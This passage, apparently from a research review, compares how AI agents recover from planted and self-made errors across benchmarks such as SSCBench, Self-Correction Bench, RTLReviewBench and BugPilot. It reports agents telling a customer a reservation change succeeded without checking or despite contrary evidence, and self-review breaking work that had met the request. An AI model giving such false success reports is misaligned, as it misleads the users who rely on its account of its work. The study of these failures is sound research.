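| Claude Opus 5, ordinary prompt | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt to consider edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, ordinary prompt | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompt to consider edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Self-review found some real defects, but it also led agents to break work that had met the request. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it lowered the first rate by 14.6 points and raised the second by 5.7. Users who care mainly about the requested change would have been better off without the review.

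### The same fault with different evidence

Two agents can encounter the same planted fault and make the same false statement for different reasons. In the airline test from *SSCBench*, one agent may see that the reservation is unchanged, disregard that evidence, and tell the customer that the change succeeded. Another may tell the customer the same thing without having checked the reservation.

He and colleagues separate these cases by recording when the agent first relies on the affected fact and when it first sees enough evidence to contradict the false report. The published rates make it possible to reconstruct the outcomes of all 141 runs:

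| When the contradicting record appeared | Runs | Treated the false report as true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the fact | 57 | 17 |
| After the agent first used the fact | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

When agents saw the record in time, they relied on the false report in 30% of runs. Otherwise, they always relied on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on it in every run, but this doesn't show that they are equally unreliable, because DeepSeek never saw the record, while Terra saw it in time in two of its 25 runs and too late in 20.

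The table alone doesn't prove that seeing the record prevented errors, since more careful agents may look things up more often. A second experiment by He and colleagues provides better evidence. When they removed a cue to look up the reservation, lookups fell from 61 to 18 of 115 runs, and agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Zhao and colleagues studied agents' own errors on Terminal-Bench and found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs did they respond while recovery was still possible. This suggests that failing agents disregard warnings, though not necessarily warnings about the error that caused the failure. An error message may concern something else, and the first sign of the error that caused the failure often came too late for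 the agent to recover.

### Deliberate and accidental bugs

A few studies compare planted and natural errors directly, but none tests whether a coding agent recovers from both during a run. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a user's question or in the model's own unfinished answer, mostly in mathematics problems. Across 14 older models, success was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's answer. Recovery can therefore depend on whether the error appears to be the model's own.

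Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Placing a planted error in a model's own answer reproduces the effect of authorship, but not the difficulty of catching an error that the model made because it didn't know better. However, the sample leaves out errors that the models corrected immediately, which makes natural errors look especially hard to catch.

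In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewed 42 hardware designs with two kinds of bug. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had written by accident (5.6%) and 9 of 504 that came from a small deliberate change (1.8%). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A swapped operator may be easier to spot than a mistake in code that a model wrote to look correct. The reviewers did not have to repair the bugs and had not written the buggy code earlier in the same conversation.

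*BugPilot* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 add features to working repositories and collected the bugs that it introduced by accident. These were harder for three models to fix than bugs that the same agent had introduced on purpose. Bugs from SWE-smith, the source of ImpasseBench's tasks, were the easiest. Accidental bugs may be harder partly because a new feature involves more code. The models were given the bugs as someone else's, so the comparison probably understates how hard it is for them to recover from their own.

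Planted bugs vary in realism. The ratings in *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, range from obvious sabotage with a made-up justification to changes that resemble honest mistakes. Some benchmarks use both planted faults and agents' own mistakes. *ParaRecover* (2026) takes errors from real runs of tool-using agents to represent natural failures, and injects 14 kinds of error into correct runs to control the variety and difficulty of the errors.

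Planted faults are the best way to measure how much a known change lowers success, because researchers can run the same task with and without the fault. Records of ordinary runs show which errors agents make, but not, by themselves, which error caused a failure. Researchers can estimate that for one agent by repeatedly resuming the failed run partway through, but this takes hundreds of runs per failure.

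A direct comparison could combine these methods. Researchers would save a run just after the agent had written a bug and continue it many times with the original conversation. They would also plant the same bug in the same code, in runs where the agent had not written it, and give both groups the same tests and number of steps. The difference in repair rates would measure the effect of the agent having made the mistake itself. Repeating the comparison with typical planted bugs would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the bugs themselves.
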